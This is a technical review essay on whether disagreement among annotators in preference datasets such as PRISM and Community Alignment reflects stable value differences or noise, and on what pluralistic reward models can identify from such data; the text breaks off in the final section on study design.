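*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers some of the most detailed evidence for the first reading. Four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their answers. Two months later, the same four judged whether each label and explanation was valid. On the scale of the researchers' model, the variance was 1.16 between judges, 0.94 between items, and 0.23 for the tendency of certain judges to accept certain people's labels. Chew and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects stable differences between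 people more than items that everyone finds difficult.

The numbers support a weaker conclusion. Items mattered almost as much as judges. The figure for judges comes from only four people and reflects how strict they were in general. The 16 combinations of judge and labeler include each person judging their own work, so some of the 0.23 may come from people approving their own explanations. The model also has no term for a judge's stable opinion of a particular item, so any such opinions fall into the residual, which makes up about 58% of the variance on the model's scale.

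*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports that a model can predict moderately well, from an item alone, how much annotators will disagree about it. This shows that disagreement isn't spread randomly over items, but not that the items are ambiguous, since a clear statement about abortion would also divide people predictably.

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, finds evidence that some disagreement is real and some is not. Annotators' political and racial attitudes correlate with their judgments of toxicity, but demographic traits don't consistently explain disagreement about word similarity or whether one sentence follows from another. The survey also cites a 2025 study in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four tasks, which suggests that part of the disagreement comes from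 individual annotators' inconsistency.

None of these studies had several people judge the same comparisons twice in the same format, so they cannot show what share of the disagreement in preference data is persistent. The evidence for lasting differences is strongest for offensive language, where groups from different regions judged the same comments. It is weaker for length and format, although these are the most common apparent reasons for disagreement in preference data.

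Both readings can also be true of the same comparison. Xu and Jurgens point out that people with different backgrounds may interpret ambiguous language differently. When a prompt is unclear, annotators can fill in what they would have wanted, so their choices may reflect their values even though a clearer prompt would have made them agree.

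## Which preference datasets allow the question to be answered?

Answering the question requires a dataset that records who made each choice, in which several people judge the same comparisons and some of them judge the same comparison twice. No large public preference dataset meets all these conditions.

The table compares seven collections. HH is Anthropic's early dataset of choices about helpfulness and harmlessness. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) introduced PRISM, and *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 530 returning PRISM participants. The Community Alignment dataset was collected after a separate survey of 15,000 people, which has its own row.

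| Collection | Who chose the prompts | People per comparison | Judgments per person | Repeated judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | Annotators | 1 | About 1,470 on average | No |
| PRISM | Participants | 1 | Median of 19 | Only by accident |
| PRISM-X | Participants | 1 | 4 first choices, 4 rankings | No |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Researchers, from existing collections | 3 to 5 | 20 to 30 on average | No |
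| Community Alignment | Researchers at first, then annotators | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts, 1 for annotators' own prompts | Median of 67 | No |
| Community Alignment survey | Researchers, who assigned them at random | About 1,000 in each country | 20 | No |
| DICES-350 (safety ratings) | Researchers, from existing conversations | 104 | 350 | No |

HH has the most judgments per person, but the public data don't show who made which choice, so nobody can use them to compare annotators. HelpSteer2's developers originally published only the average of several annotators' scores, which hid any disagreement, but they later released the individual scores (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*).

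### Who raises which topics in PRISM

PRISM asked its 1,500 participants, who were born in 75 countries, to hold six conversations each: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them and two about something controversial. In each conversation, the participant wrote an opening message, and up to four models from a pool of 21 responded. The participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the highest-rated model.

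To find out whether different people raise different topics, Kirk and colleagues sorted 70% of the opening messages into 22 topics and tested whether gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted the topic. After they accounted for the type of conversation, 11% of the relationships were significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, and older people raised elections and travel more often than younger people. Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region.

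Topic and person are therefore partly confounded in PRISM. Among small groups of very similar messages, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as a random sample would be. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. Preferences still differed within such groups, so topic can't fully explain the differences.

However, people who asked the same question usually judged different responses. If each person sees four models chosen at random from 21, two people share at least two models only 15% of the time. Even then, the same model may have given them different responses.

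What people talk about also affects which models they seem to prefer. Zephyr-7B ranked high in controversial conversations but not in open-ended ones, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. A group that talked more about controversies would seem to like Zephyr-7B more than other groups do. To reduce this problem, Kirk and colleagues ranked the models using equal numbers of each type of conversation. Mistral-7B still ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall. This could reflect different preferences, the topics people raised within each type of conversation, or chance, since rankings based on only 100 people were unstable.

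### Comparing responses to the same prompt

PRISM participants rated several responses to each opening message. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) therefore compares each response only with others in the same conversation. This removes the effect of how generously a participant rates, as a choice between two responses does, and also the effect of the topic's difficulty. After adjustment for other features, a response one standard deviation longer than another to the same message received 5.6 more points out of 100.

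This approach doesn't remove every effect of the prompt. Response length affected ratings more when the participant's message was long or the subject was controversial. People who usually write long messages could therefore seem to have an unusual preference for long responses, much as annotators A and B seemed to differ because they saw different prompts.

Chen and colleagues checked for this by letting the weight on length vary with message length and conversation type, and the stable differences between participants hardly changed. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person's ratings vary, the average weight on length was 0.23 and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of participants prefer shorter responses.

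The check did not cover specific topics, and a second method with fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm the differences. But participants' written comments support the differences, since people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones.

PRISM is much less useful for identifying which participants hold which preferences. Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights twice, once from each random half of that person's conversations. The two estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Even in simulations where people really did differ by the estimated amount, the correlation for length was only 0.044, because three conversations contain so little information about one person.

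A standard formula from testing gives the reliability of an estimate based on k times as much data, where r is the original reliability:

new reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If three conversations per annotator give a reliability of 0.044, each annotator would need about 65 conversations to reach 0.5 and about 260 to reach 0.8, but the median in PRISM is six.

This helps explain why personal information hardly improved predictions. A model that made the same predictions for everyone had 65.8% accuracy in predicting which of two responses a participant would rate higher. Adding the most useful personal information raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model that still made the same predictions for everyone raised it by 1.11.

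### Bringing PRISM's participants back

Kirk and colleagues ran a new experiment to test whether personalization helps. They trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on PRISM. One learned from everyone's ratings together, and the other also learned a separate adjustment for each participant. The returning participants then wrote new messages and saw responses from four models: the two trained versions, the original Llama model, and a Llama model that received a written description of the participant. They didn't know which model was which.

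| Model | Share of first choices |
|---|---|
| Trained on PRISM, personalized | 31.8% |
| Trained on PRISM, same for everyone | 28.5% |
| Original Llama | 22.0% |
| Llama with a description of the participant | 17.7% |

All four models responded to the same message, so topic differences can't explain why one did better than another. Training on PRISM clearly helped, but personalization added little. The difference between the trained versions with and without personalization was borderline significant for first choices. After longer conversations, participants rated the personalized version about 1.5 points higher out of 100.

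The small gain might mean that people want similar things, or that PRISM has too few conversations per person for a model to learn what each one wants. Kirk and colleagues suggest another explanation. If participants returned to the subjects they had raised two years earlier, the shared model may already have learned what people who raise those subjects tend to like. It would then be partly personalized without any information about who was asking. Researchers could test this by having participants judge responses to one another's messages.

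The experiment also provides some evidence about participants' consistency. They both rated and ranked the four models after each set of conversations, and the top-rated model was also the top-ranked one 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Since people gave both answers in the same session, the mismatches probably reflect imprecise judgments more than changed values. 92% agreed that the description of good AI behavior they had written two years earlier still reflected their preferences, but they had the old text in front of them, which makes it easy to agree.

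### Shared prompts in Community Alignment

Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM. If a conversation is equally informative in both datasets, 26 conversations would give a reliability of about 0.28 for the weight on length, which is still poor. The most active annotator completed 249 conversations, which would give a reliability of about 0.79.

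The dataset helps separate annotators' values from the comparisons they were assigned, mainly because at least ten people judged the same responses to each of 2,582 prompts. That gives at least 25,820 shared judgments, or 11% of the dataset. All of them come from the first turn of a conversation, because annotators wrote the later messages themselves.

The shared prompts mostly cover everyday subjects, such as travel, writing and career advice. The organizers had a language model write them and told it to avoid politics, health, hate speech and human rights, among other subjects. They later invited annotators to write their own prompts about subjects like religion and politics. The annotators' prompts therefore overlap least on the subjects where people's values may conflict most.

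The organizers checked for careless annotators with attention tests in which only one response was relevant to the prompt. These tests are well suited to studying disagreement because an annotator with unusual values had no reason to fail them.

Community Alignment has ten or more annotators on each of thousands of prompts, while the earlier MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets have about four per comparison. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* incorrectly describes Community Alignment as the first preference dataset in which several annotators judge the same prompts. In a footnote, the paper excludes DICES, which has several annotators per conversation, because it covers safety and not general preferences. That reason doesn't exclude MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which cover general preferences.

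### How much spread would chance produce?

The survey that preceded the dataset used two scales from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize autonomy and tolerance.

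Each of the 15,000 participants saw a random 20 of 60 prompts and, for each one, chose among four responses: one from each end of a value scale, a balanced one and a default response from Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers scored the first three as 0, 1 and 0.5, left out choices of the default, and averaged each person's scores. People varied widely within every country, and many fell into each of the four combinations of values.

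Some of this variation would appear even if everyone had the same values. The two scales account for 70% of the prompts, or 42. If these are evenly divided, each person sees about seven prompts per scale. Suppose everyone chooses at random between the three scored responses. The variance of one answer is then

((0 − 0.5)² + (0.5 − 0.5)² + (1 − 0.5)²) / 3 = 1/6

and the standard deviation of an average over seven answers is √(1/6 ÷ 7), or about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

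The actual figure would be higher because many people chose the default response, which leaves fewer answers to average:

| Country | Default chosen | Usable answers per scale | Standard deviation from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61% | 2.7 | 0.25 |
| Italy | 53% | 3.3 | 0.23 |
| France | 51% | 3.4 | 0.22 |
| Brazil | 45% | 3.9 | 0.21 |
| India | 35% | 4.6 | 0.19 |

With three usable answers on each scale, about 14% of these identical people would fall into each of the four combinations of values. The same spread can arise without any random choices. Suppose everyone firmly prefers the traditional response on seven prompts, the balanced one on seven and the secular one on seven. If each person sees a random seven of these 21 prompts, their averages will have a standard deviation of about 0.13 only because they saw different prompts.

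The researchers don't correct for this. It also affects their finding that people vary much more than the 21 language models they tested, because they averaged each model's scores over all the prompts but each person's over only a few. They report that the models' English responses match 41% of human preferences, but chance variation in people's scores could have lowered that figure. Their finding that the models lean toward secular-rational and self-expression values is more reliable, since it doesn't depend on how widely people's scores vary.

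The results also looked similar in all five countries. The researchers suggest this is because the prompts were about everyday matters, but scores that mostly reflect chance would look similar everywhere too.

People may still differ as much as the researchers believe, and the survey data could show whether they do. An analyst could average each person's answers over half of their prompts and check how well that average predicts their answers to the other half. The researchers assigned prompts at random, so if everyone shared the same values, the two halves would be unrelated, apart from a slight negative relationship because nobody sees the same prompt twice.

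### Responses that hide disagreement

A dataset can also make annotators look more alike than they are. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are grieving. One annotator would prefer a response that mentions faith, and another would prefer a secular one. If all the responses are secular, the annotators' choices won't reveal this difference, however many comparisons they judge.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* shows that the candidate responses annotators choose from often leave out some values. Developers usually generate these candidates by running a model several times on the same prompt. Of the four-response sets generated this way from the survey prompts, only 15% included a response with traditional values, and 30% included one with survival values.

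They then asked each model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes a second of that kind less likely. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, although the instruction mentioned neither.

To see how much the choice of responses matters for training, the researchers took prompts from PRISM and replaced the human annotators with a language model that always favored one value. They trained Llama models on its choices and measured how often the result expressed that value more strongly than the original model did. A score of 50% means that training had no effect. For Llama 3.1 8B and one common training method, the scores were:

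| Value favored | Ordinary sampling, one model | PRISM's original responses, 21 models | Varied sampling, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Two simulated annotators with opposite views on tradition therefore had almost no effect on the trained models when the responses came from ordinary sampling. Using 21 different models helped only a little, because those models tend to express similar values. The later turns of PRISM conversations may hide even more disagreement, because participants were choosing between two responses from the same model.

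Varied sampling only partly solves the problem. About 40% of the sets still had no response with traditional values, and a model asked for diverse values may overlook differences that matter to annotators. People may also pass over the value-laden responses. In the survey, Americans chose the default response 61% of the time, even though the researchers had selected the other three to represent different values. Many of them may have just wanted a plain answer, and those choices are weak evidence of where they stand on either scale.

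## What does this mean for reward models meant to represent several sets of values?

Most preference datasets contain too few shared or repeated judgments to show who holds which values. A pluralistic reward model trained on them will still produce groups or personal weights, because training looks for whatever predicts the choices best. The four main kinds of model need different data and go wrong in different ways:

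| Kind of model | What it estimates | Data that identify it | False result when the data fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden groups | A few reward functions and the share of people who hold each | Several choices by the same person, or choices among three or more responses | One indifferent group instead of two opposed ones, or groups that are really topics |
| Personal positions | Where each person stands in a feature space that everyone shares | More comparisons per person than there are features, or responses that vary in only a few ways | Weights that describe a person's training data and nothing else |
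| Mean and spread | Each response's average reward and how much rewards vary | Choices plus judgments of single responses | Spreads in arbitrary units |
| Personal corrections | How one person's ratings relate to a shared reward | Many ratings per person on comparable material | Differences in material that look like differences in people |

### Hidden groups

A mixture model assumes that annotators belong to a few hidden groups, each with its own reward function. Training alternates between two steps. It first estimates each annotator's chance of belonging to each group, based on how well that group's reward function predicts the annotator's choices. It then refits each group's reward function, weighting each annotator's choices by their estimated chance of belonging to that group.

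Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that choices between two responses can fail to reveal groups with different preferences, however many people take part. Suppose half of all annotators have exactly the opposite feature weights to the other half. If one half picks the first response 73% of the time, the other half picks it 27% of the time. Across all annotators, each response is picked 50% of the time on every comparison, which is the same data that a population with no preferences would produce.

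The paper states this result for any finite number of choices per person, but the proof covers only one. Two choices by the same person already help. If everyone judges the comparison above twice, their answers match 61% of the time with two opposed groups and 50% with no preferences, provided nobody repeats an answer from memory.

Choices among three responses also reveal the groups, even if each person makes only one choice. Suppose a short, a medium and a long response have rewards of −1, 0 and 1 for half the annotators, and 1, 0 and −1 for the other half. When the Bradley–Terry model is extended to three options, the chance of choosing each response is proportional to e raised to its reward:

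| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| Second half | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Everyone together | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| A population with no preferences | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The medium response's low share reveals the split because the model assumes that reward rises or falls in a straight line with length, which rules out a slight dislike of medium-length responses shared by everyone. Without that assumption, an analyst could use pairwise comparisons to distinguish the two explanations. A shared dislike strong enough to produce these shares would make people pick the short response over the medium one 61% of the time, while the two opposed groups together would pick it 50% of the time.

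The proof for three options comes from econometrics. It also requires that the features vary in enough independent ways and that what annotators see does not depend on their values. Chidambaram and colleagues justify the second condition by saying that prompts are randomly assigned to annotators. Prompts were not randomly assigned in PRISM, and neither were the prompts that Community Alignment annotators wrote themselves.

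Groups that are identifiable in theory can still be hard to find. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated people who each had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and who each made one choice. When people chose among three options, the best of the trained models predicted 58% of choices for each of the opposed personalities. With two options, the figures were 52% and 55%. Models trained on plenty of data labeled with each person's true personality reached 76% and 77%.

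*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a model without groups. Choices of the best of three options can show whether people who like one response also tend to like another, which choices between two can't. In preference data, however, the three options would be responses to the same prompt, so these choices can't show whether people who like hedged medical answers also like hedged political ones. To learn that, a developer needs the same people's choices on both topics.

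### Two opposed groups that average to nothing

The position paper *Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure* (2026) simulates two groups with opposing preferences over five attributes and fits one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's choices. The fitted weights are close to zero. The mean squared error of the predictions is 0.008 for the whole population but 0.06 to 0.07 within each group. The model would have an error of that size if it predicted 50% where one group chooses a response 75% of the time and the other 25%. As the groups move further apart, the ratio of within-group error to overall error rises from 1.08 to 4.32.

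The paper's conclusion that aggregate choices can't identify conflicting groups at any sample size is too strong as a general claim. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that choices identify two Bradley–Terry groups in all but exceptional cases. One exception is two exactly opposed groups of exactly equal size.

Avoiding the exceptions helps little in practice. Suppose 55% of people are in one group and 45% are in a group with opposite preferences. The first group's favorite gets 52.3% of all choices when the reward gap is one unit, and 53.8% when it is two units. A single, almost indifferent group could produce 52.3% and 54.6% on the same comparisons. The 0.8-point difference between 53.8% and 54.6% would reach two standard errors only with about 15,000 choices at the larger gap.

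If the data show who made each choice, about a dozen people are enough to tell two groups from one indifferent group. When each person judges two comparisons with a gap of two units, that person's two choices will agree 79% of the time if there are two groups and 50% of the time if there is one indifferent group.

Rankings also carry far more information than single choices. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*, full rankings of six items are enough to identify two groups, except in special cases, and full rankings of ten items are enough to identify up to 24. All these results assume that people differ in stable ways. Saravanan and colleagues treat whether they do as a separate question, which a developer has to settle first.

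### Positions in a shared feature space

A developer can also represent each person by a position instead of a group. In an ideal-point model, each response is a point in a space with d features. Each person has a favorite point and prefers whichever response is closer to it. Everyone shares one metric, a way of measuring distance that determines how much each feature counts.

Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, prove that if each person makes at most d comparisons, the data generally provide no information about the shared metric, even with infinitely many people who report exactly how much closer one response is than the other.

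Suppose there are two features, length and formality, which count with weights a and b. The squared distance from a person's favorite point (u₁, u₂) to a response at (x₁, x₂) is

a(x₁ − u₁)² + b(x₂ − u₂)²

An annotator compares a plain response at (0, 0) with a longer one at (1, 0), and then with a more formal one at (0, 1). In both cases the plain response is further away, by 0.5 in squared distance. This gives two equations:

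a(2u₁ − 1) = 0.5

b(2u₂ − 1) = 0.5

If length and formality count equally (a = b = 1), the annotator's favorite point is (0.75, 0.75). If formality counts five times as much (a = 1, b = 5), it is (0.75, 0.55). Both fit the measurements perfectly. Each additional annotator adds two measurements and two unknowns, so a and b remain undetermined no matter how many people take part.

The result assumes that the compared responses differ in unrelated directions. Suppose instead that the annotator compares (0, 0) with (0, 1) and (0, 0) with (0, 2), so the responses differ only in formality. In the second comparison, the plain response is closer by 1 if b = 1 and by 9 if b = 5. These two comparisons are enough to find b, even if the responses have a thousand other features, because those features don't vary.

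If a subset of the responses varies in only r ways, each person needs to make about r + 1 comparisons within it. Wang, So and Vinayak learn the metric separately on many such subsets, then combine the results. In simulations with ten features and noisy choices, two comparisons per person could be enough for a good estimate when each subset varied in only one way.

However, the method needs many such sets. If each set varies in only one way, finding the whole metric takes at least d(d + 1)/2 sets, where d is the number of features. That is 55 sets for ten features, but about 8.4 million for the 4,096 numbers that one widely used reward model uses to represent a response. Knowing the metric also isn't enough to locate an individual who has made too few comparisons.

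### A few shared directions

To reduce the number of unknowns, developers often give each person weights on a handful of directions learned from everyone's choices. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split these weights into a shared part and a personal part:

reward for person u = e · V(w + δᵤ)

Here e is the list of numbers that represents a response, the columns of V are the shared directions, w is the population's weights, and δᵤ is person u's departure from them. A developer can mix the columns of V in any reversible way and adjust the weights to compensate without changing any prediction. The data therefore determine the combined directions Vw and Vδᵤ but not the separate columns. If a developer labels the first column "caution" and treats each person's weight on it as how much they care about caution, the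 result depends on an arbitrary choice of axes.

LoRe, an earlier method, requires each person's weights to be nonnegative and add up to one, so with only one shared direction it can't represent people with opposite tastes. On simulated users of this kind, it predicted 51% of choices correctly, while the method without the restriction predicted 89%.

### Average reward and spread

Some reward models predict an average reward r and a spread s for each response, so that a response that divides people can have a large spread. The chance that response 1 beats response 2 is then

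Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that choices alone can't fully determine such a model. Adding the same number to every r doesn't change its predictions, and neither does multiplying every r and every s by the same positive number. For example, average rewards of 1 and 0 with spreads of 1 give a 76% chance that the first response is chosen, and so do average rewards of 3 and 0 with spreads of 3. Because people only compare responses to the same prompt, an unrestricted model could even use a different multiplier for each prompt. A developer who ranks prompts by spread to find the most divisive ones could then be ranking arbitrary numbers.

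The paper's remedy is to add two "anchors". In this case, an anchor is a quality threshold for single responses, such as "acceptable" or "good", and not a comparison that everyone judges. Let the thresholds be τ₁ and τ₂, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the normal curve that correspond to the chances of clearing them. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = τ₁ + s·z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 93% of judgments put a response above the lower threshold while 7% put it above the upper one. The response's average reward is 0.5 and its spread is about 0.34. Another response with figures of 60% and 40% has the same average, but its spread is about 1.97.

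In the paper's experiments on real preference data, the threshold labels come from other reward models and from language models acting as judges. These labels can fix the units, but a judge that scores each response once doesn't show how much people differ. Labels from people would be more informative if everyone meant the same thing by "good". Even then, the spread in their labels would combine stable differences between people with changes in each person's own judgment.

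### Corrections for individual annotators

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, keeps one shared reward model and corrects its scores for each annotator. PRISM participants rated responses on a scale that the data record as 0 to 100, and some gave higher or more varied ratings than others. PEBS fits a straight line for each participant:

rating = slope × shared reward + offset

A line fitted to only a few ratings is unreliable, so PEBS moves each person's estimates toward the average for all participants. This is called shrinkage. The share that the person's own estimate contributes is

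(variance between people) / (variance between people + sampling variance of this person's estimate)

Suppose slopes have a mean of 6 and a variance of 4 across people. One participant's estimated slope is 10, with a sampling variance of 12. The estimate gets a weight of 4/(4 + 12), or 0.25, so the corrected slope is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7. With twelve times as many ratings, the sampling variance would fall to 1 and the corrected slope would be 9.2.

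On PRISM, using one line to convert rewards to ratings for everyone gave a typical error of 25.5 points. Fitting a separate line for each person reduced it to 23.7, and shrinkage reduced it further to 23.3. But these corrections mostly describe how people use the rating scale. Part of the improvement remained even when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information, because the offset alone can correct for generous and harsh raters. As long as a person's slope is positive, the corrected scores rank responses exactly as the shared model does, even for two participants with opposite views on length. PEBS therefore predicted the same 68.3% of pairwise preferences with or without personal corrections.

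Developers could apply shrinkage to value weights too, but it protects only against noise, not against differences in which comparisons people were assigned. Suppose everyone shares annotator A's rule about length, half of them receive A's mix of prompts and half receive B's, and each makes 100 comparisons. The fitted length weights then have a variance of about 0.91 between people, but the sampling variance is only about 0.06, so shrinkage would move A's misleading weight only from 1.17 to 1.12. For people with unusual values and few judgments, shrinkage goes too far and moves them most of the way to the majority's preferences.

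### How a model invents groups from topics

A mixture model fitted to the same population can find value differences that don't exist. The two halves differ only in their mix of technical and casual prompts, but a model with two groups and one length weight per group will find one group that likes long responses and another that likes short ones. With 200 people making 20 choices each, its log-likelihood will on average be over 260 higher than that of a single-group model with one length weight, so any standard criterion would select the two-group model.

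A test on new choices by the same people won't reveal the mistake if they continue to judge the same mix of prompts. The table shows how often each model would predict a choice correctly:

| Model | Each half's usual prompts | After the halves exchange prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One length weight for everyone | 54% | 54% |
| A separate length weight for each group | 72% | 28% |
| One rule for everyone that depends on the type of prompt | 77% | 77% |

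Separate groups seem to improve accuracy by 18 percentage points, but they reduce it by 26 after the prompts are exchanged. The reward models that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained failed on exchanged prompts in a similar way.

A model can also succeed on a test by recognizing which user a response was written for. Eldagla and colleagues point out that this can happen if researchers generate separate responses for each simulated user, so they had all their simulated users judge the same pool of responses.

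Eldagla and colleagues found a simpler error of this kind in LoRe's published code. The code stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected response as a list, so the rejected ones had extra brackets and quotation marks. The test data had the same flaw. When they corrected it, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model it started from.

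### Better tests

If several people judged the same comparison, a developer can take two annotators who chose differently and test whether the model predicts who chose which response. The comparison's topic and difficulty can't help the model, because they are the same for both annotators. Guessing is right half the time. If annotator A picks hedged replies 73% of the time and annotator B picks them 27% of the time, a model that predicts from these rates will be right in 88% of their disagreements. A model that wrongly treats A as preferring long responses and B as preferring short ones will be right only half the time. The shared prompts in Community Alignment make this test possible for everyday subjects.

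Another test has people judge responses to one another's prompts. If a personalized model loses much more accuracy on these exchanged prompts than a shared model does, it has probably learned patterns specific to each person's usual topics. The shared model is a necessary baseline because the exchanged prompts may simply be harder.

Eldagla and colleagues used a test that works on existing data. They predicted each person's choices with that person's own fitted weights and then with those of another person chosen at random. For simulated users with real differences, the users' own weights were more accurate by 40 percentage points on average. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference was about zero, even though the test might have favored people's own weights, which were fitted to choices on their own topics.

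Other checks on Community Alignment gave the same result. Setting everyone's personal terms to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Personal terms didn't help even for the 37 people with at least 250 preference pairs each. For new users with only five pairs, fitting personal terms reduced accuracy by 1.2 points. The shared part of the model still beat the pretrained reward model by about three points.

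These results could mean that people hardly differ or that the method can't detect how they differ. To find out, Eldagla and colleagues planted a strong disagreement in PRISM by giving two groups opposite preferences along one direction. The method's accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so PRISM has enough data per person to reveal a difference of that kind. Weaker differences may still exist, such as the moderate ones in the earlier analysis of response length in PRISM. Even among simulated users, Eldagla and colleagues' method matched only about half to their own preferences.

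### What information about annotators buys

A developer who wants one reward model for everyone may still need to know who made each choice. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) assumes the goal is to maximize the average reward across different types of people, and proves that anonymous choices can't generally reveal which responses have the highest average.

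In one of their examples, three equally common types of people judge summaries of different lengths:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

Medium-length summaries have the lowest average reward, but they win 50.3% of their comparisons against each of the others. A model trained on anonymous choices therefore ranks them first, although only type C prefers them, and only slightly.

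The ranking also depends on which responses people compared. In another example, raising the share of one response in the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for the options in 1,519 survey questions and found that changing the mix of comparisons could reorder the options for 20% of the questions.

An approximate correction is possible if the data link two choices to the same person. The correction depends on how much choice probabilities vary from person to person, which repeated judgments would reveal. Shirali and colleagues train a model on any two comparisons judged by the same person, then use it to predict the result of repeating one comparison. If the data contain no repeats, the correction depends on how well that model extrapolates.

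A developer can learn the average reward correctly if they have a choice from every type of person on every comparison. Suppose there are two types, and response 1 leads by 2 units for one and trails by 1 unit for the other, an average lead of 0.5. Both types pick response 1 in 23.7% of cases and response 2 in 8.7%. The natural logarithm of the ratio of these percentages is 1, which is the sum of the two reward gaps, and half of that is the average lead of 0.5.

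This method ignores the 68% of cases in which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method that trains the language model directly on such choices must discard disagreements to reliably reach the right answer. They suggest training a reward model for each type instead and averaging the results. This uses all the data, but the developer must be able to identify each type's rewards, and a unit of reward must mean the same for every type. If the units differ, more decisive people will have more influence on the average.

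### Personalizing an artifact or averaging away a minority

Another position paper, *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), argues that the "average user" may not exist. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang note that it is unclear whether training on a single preference model satisfies users on average.

Averaging can harm a minority without much effect on overall accuracy. Suppose 80% of people pick hedged replies 73% of the time, and the other 20% pick them 27% of the time. One model for everyone favors hedged replies and predicts 64% of choices, while a separate model for each group would raise that to 73%. All of that nine-point gain comes from the minority, for whom accuracy rises from 27% to 73%.

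If a reward model is personalized to a difference that came only from which comparisons people saw, the harm appears when they ask about something new. For example, someone who usually chats casually might ask a technical question and get a reply that is too short. Developers who test only on people's usual prompts would miss this.

Annotator D judged only medical questions, and annotator E judged only political ones. D picked the hedged medical reply 73% of the time. If D likes hedging on every topic and a shared model gives D a blunt political reply, D would choose that reply only 27% of the time. If D and E actually share one reward function, a personalized model that gives D a hedged political reply makes an equally large mistake. Collecting more medical choices from D and more political choices from E won't show which mistake the developer is making.

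The developer can still limit the damage by using D's personal weights only for medical questions, where D's choices support them. For political questions, the developer could ask D directly or collect a few of D's judgments on that topic. The developer could also report accuracy separately for each group on shared comparisons, to avoid overlooking a minority.

The position paper on aggregate preferences proposes that work on pluralistic alignment disclose who makes up each subgroup, what the data imply about preferences within it, how much the data leave unidentified, and how the conclusions depend on the assumed mix of groups. For D and E, the last disclosure would show that the model's medical replies to D are the same under either assumption, while its political replies depend entirely on which assumption the developer chose.

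## How should comparisons be assigned to annotators to tell the two apart?

A developer who plans the collection in advance can combine random assignment, anchor comparisons, repeats and an abstain option. Suppose 200 annotators make 100 judgments each:

- 65 are of comparisons that a program draws at random from a common pool.
- 25 are of anchor comparisons, the same ones for everyone. Five anchors test each of five features, such as length and caution.
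- 10 are repeats of randomly chosen anchors, in a second session one to two weeks later.

Annotators can abstain throughout. In total, the developer gets 13,000 random judgments, 5,000 anchor judgments and 2,000 repeats.

The program should mix the anchors in with the random comparisons. *DeepFact* (2026), a study of people checking claims in long research reports, found that annotators concentrated well on the first several claims and then less well. If all the anchors came first, annotators would look more decisive on them than on the other comparisons.

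The program should also randomize which response appears on the left each time it shows a comparison. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reversed the order for its repeats, which suited that study because people were rating how similar two responses were. When people choose between responses instead, reversing the order makes someone who always clicks on the left appear to change their mind every time, and keeping the order makes them appear perfectly consistent. If 10% of annotators do this, reversing the order raises the measured rate of change by 5 percentage points and lowers the estimate of persistent disagreement (τ) by 0.10.

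### What each part of the budget buys

The standard errors below assume choices near 50–50 and a 25% chance that someone changes their answer. Only the last row allows for abstentions, at a rate of 20%.

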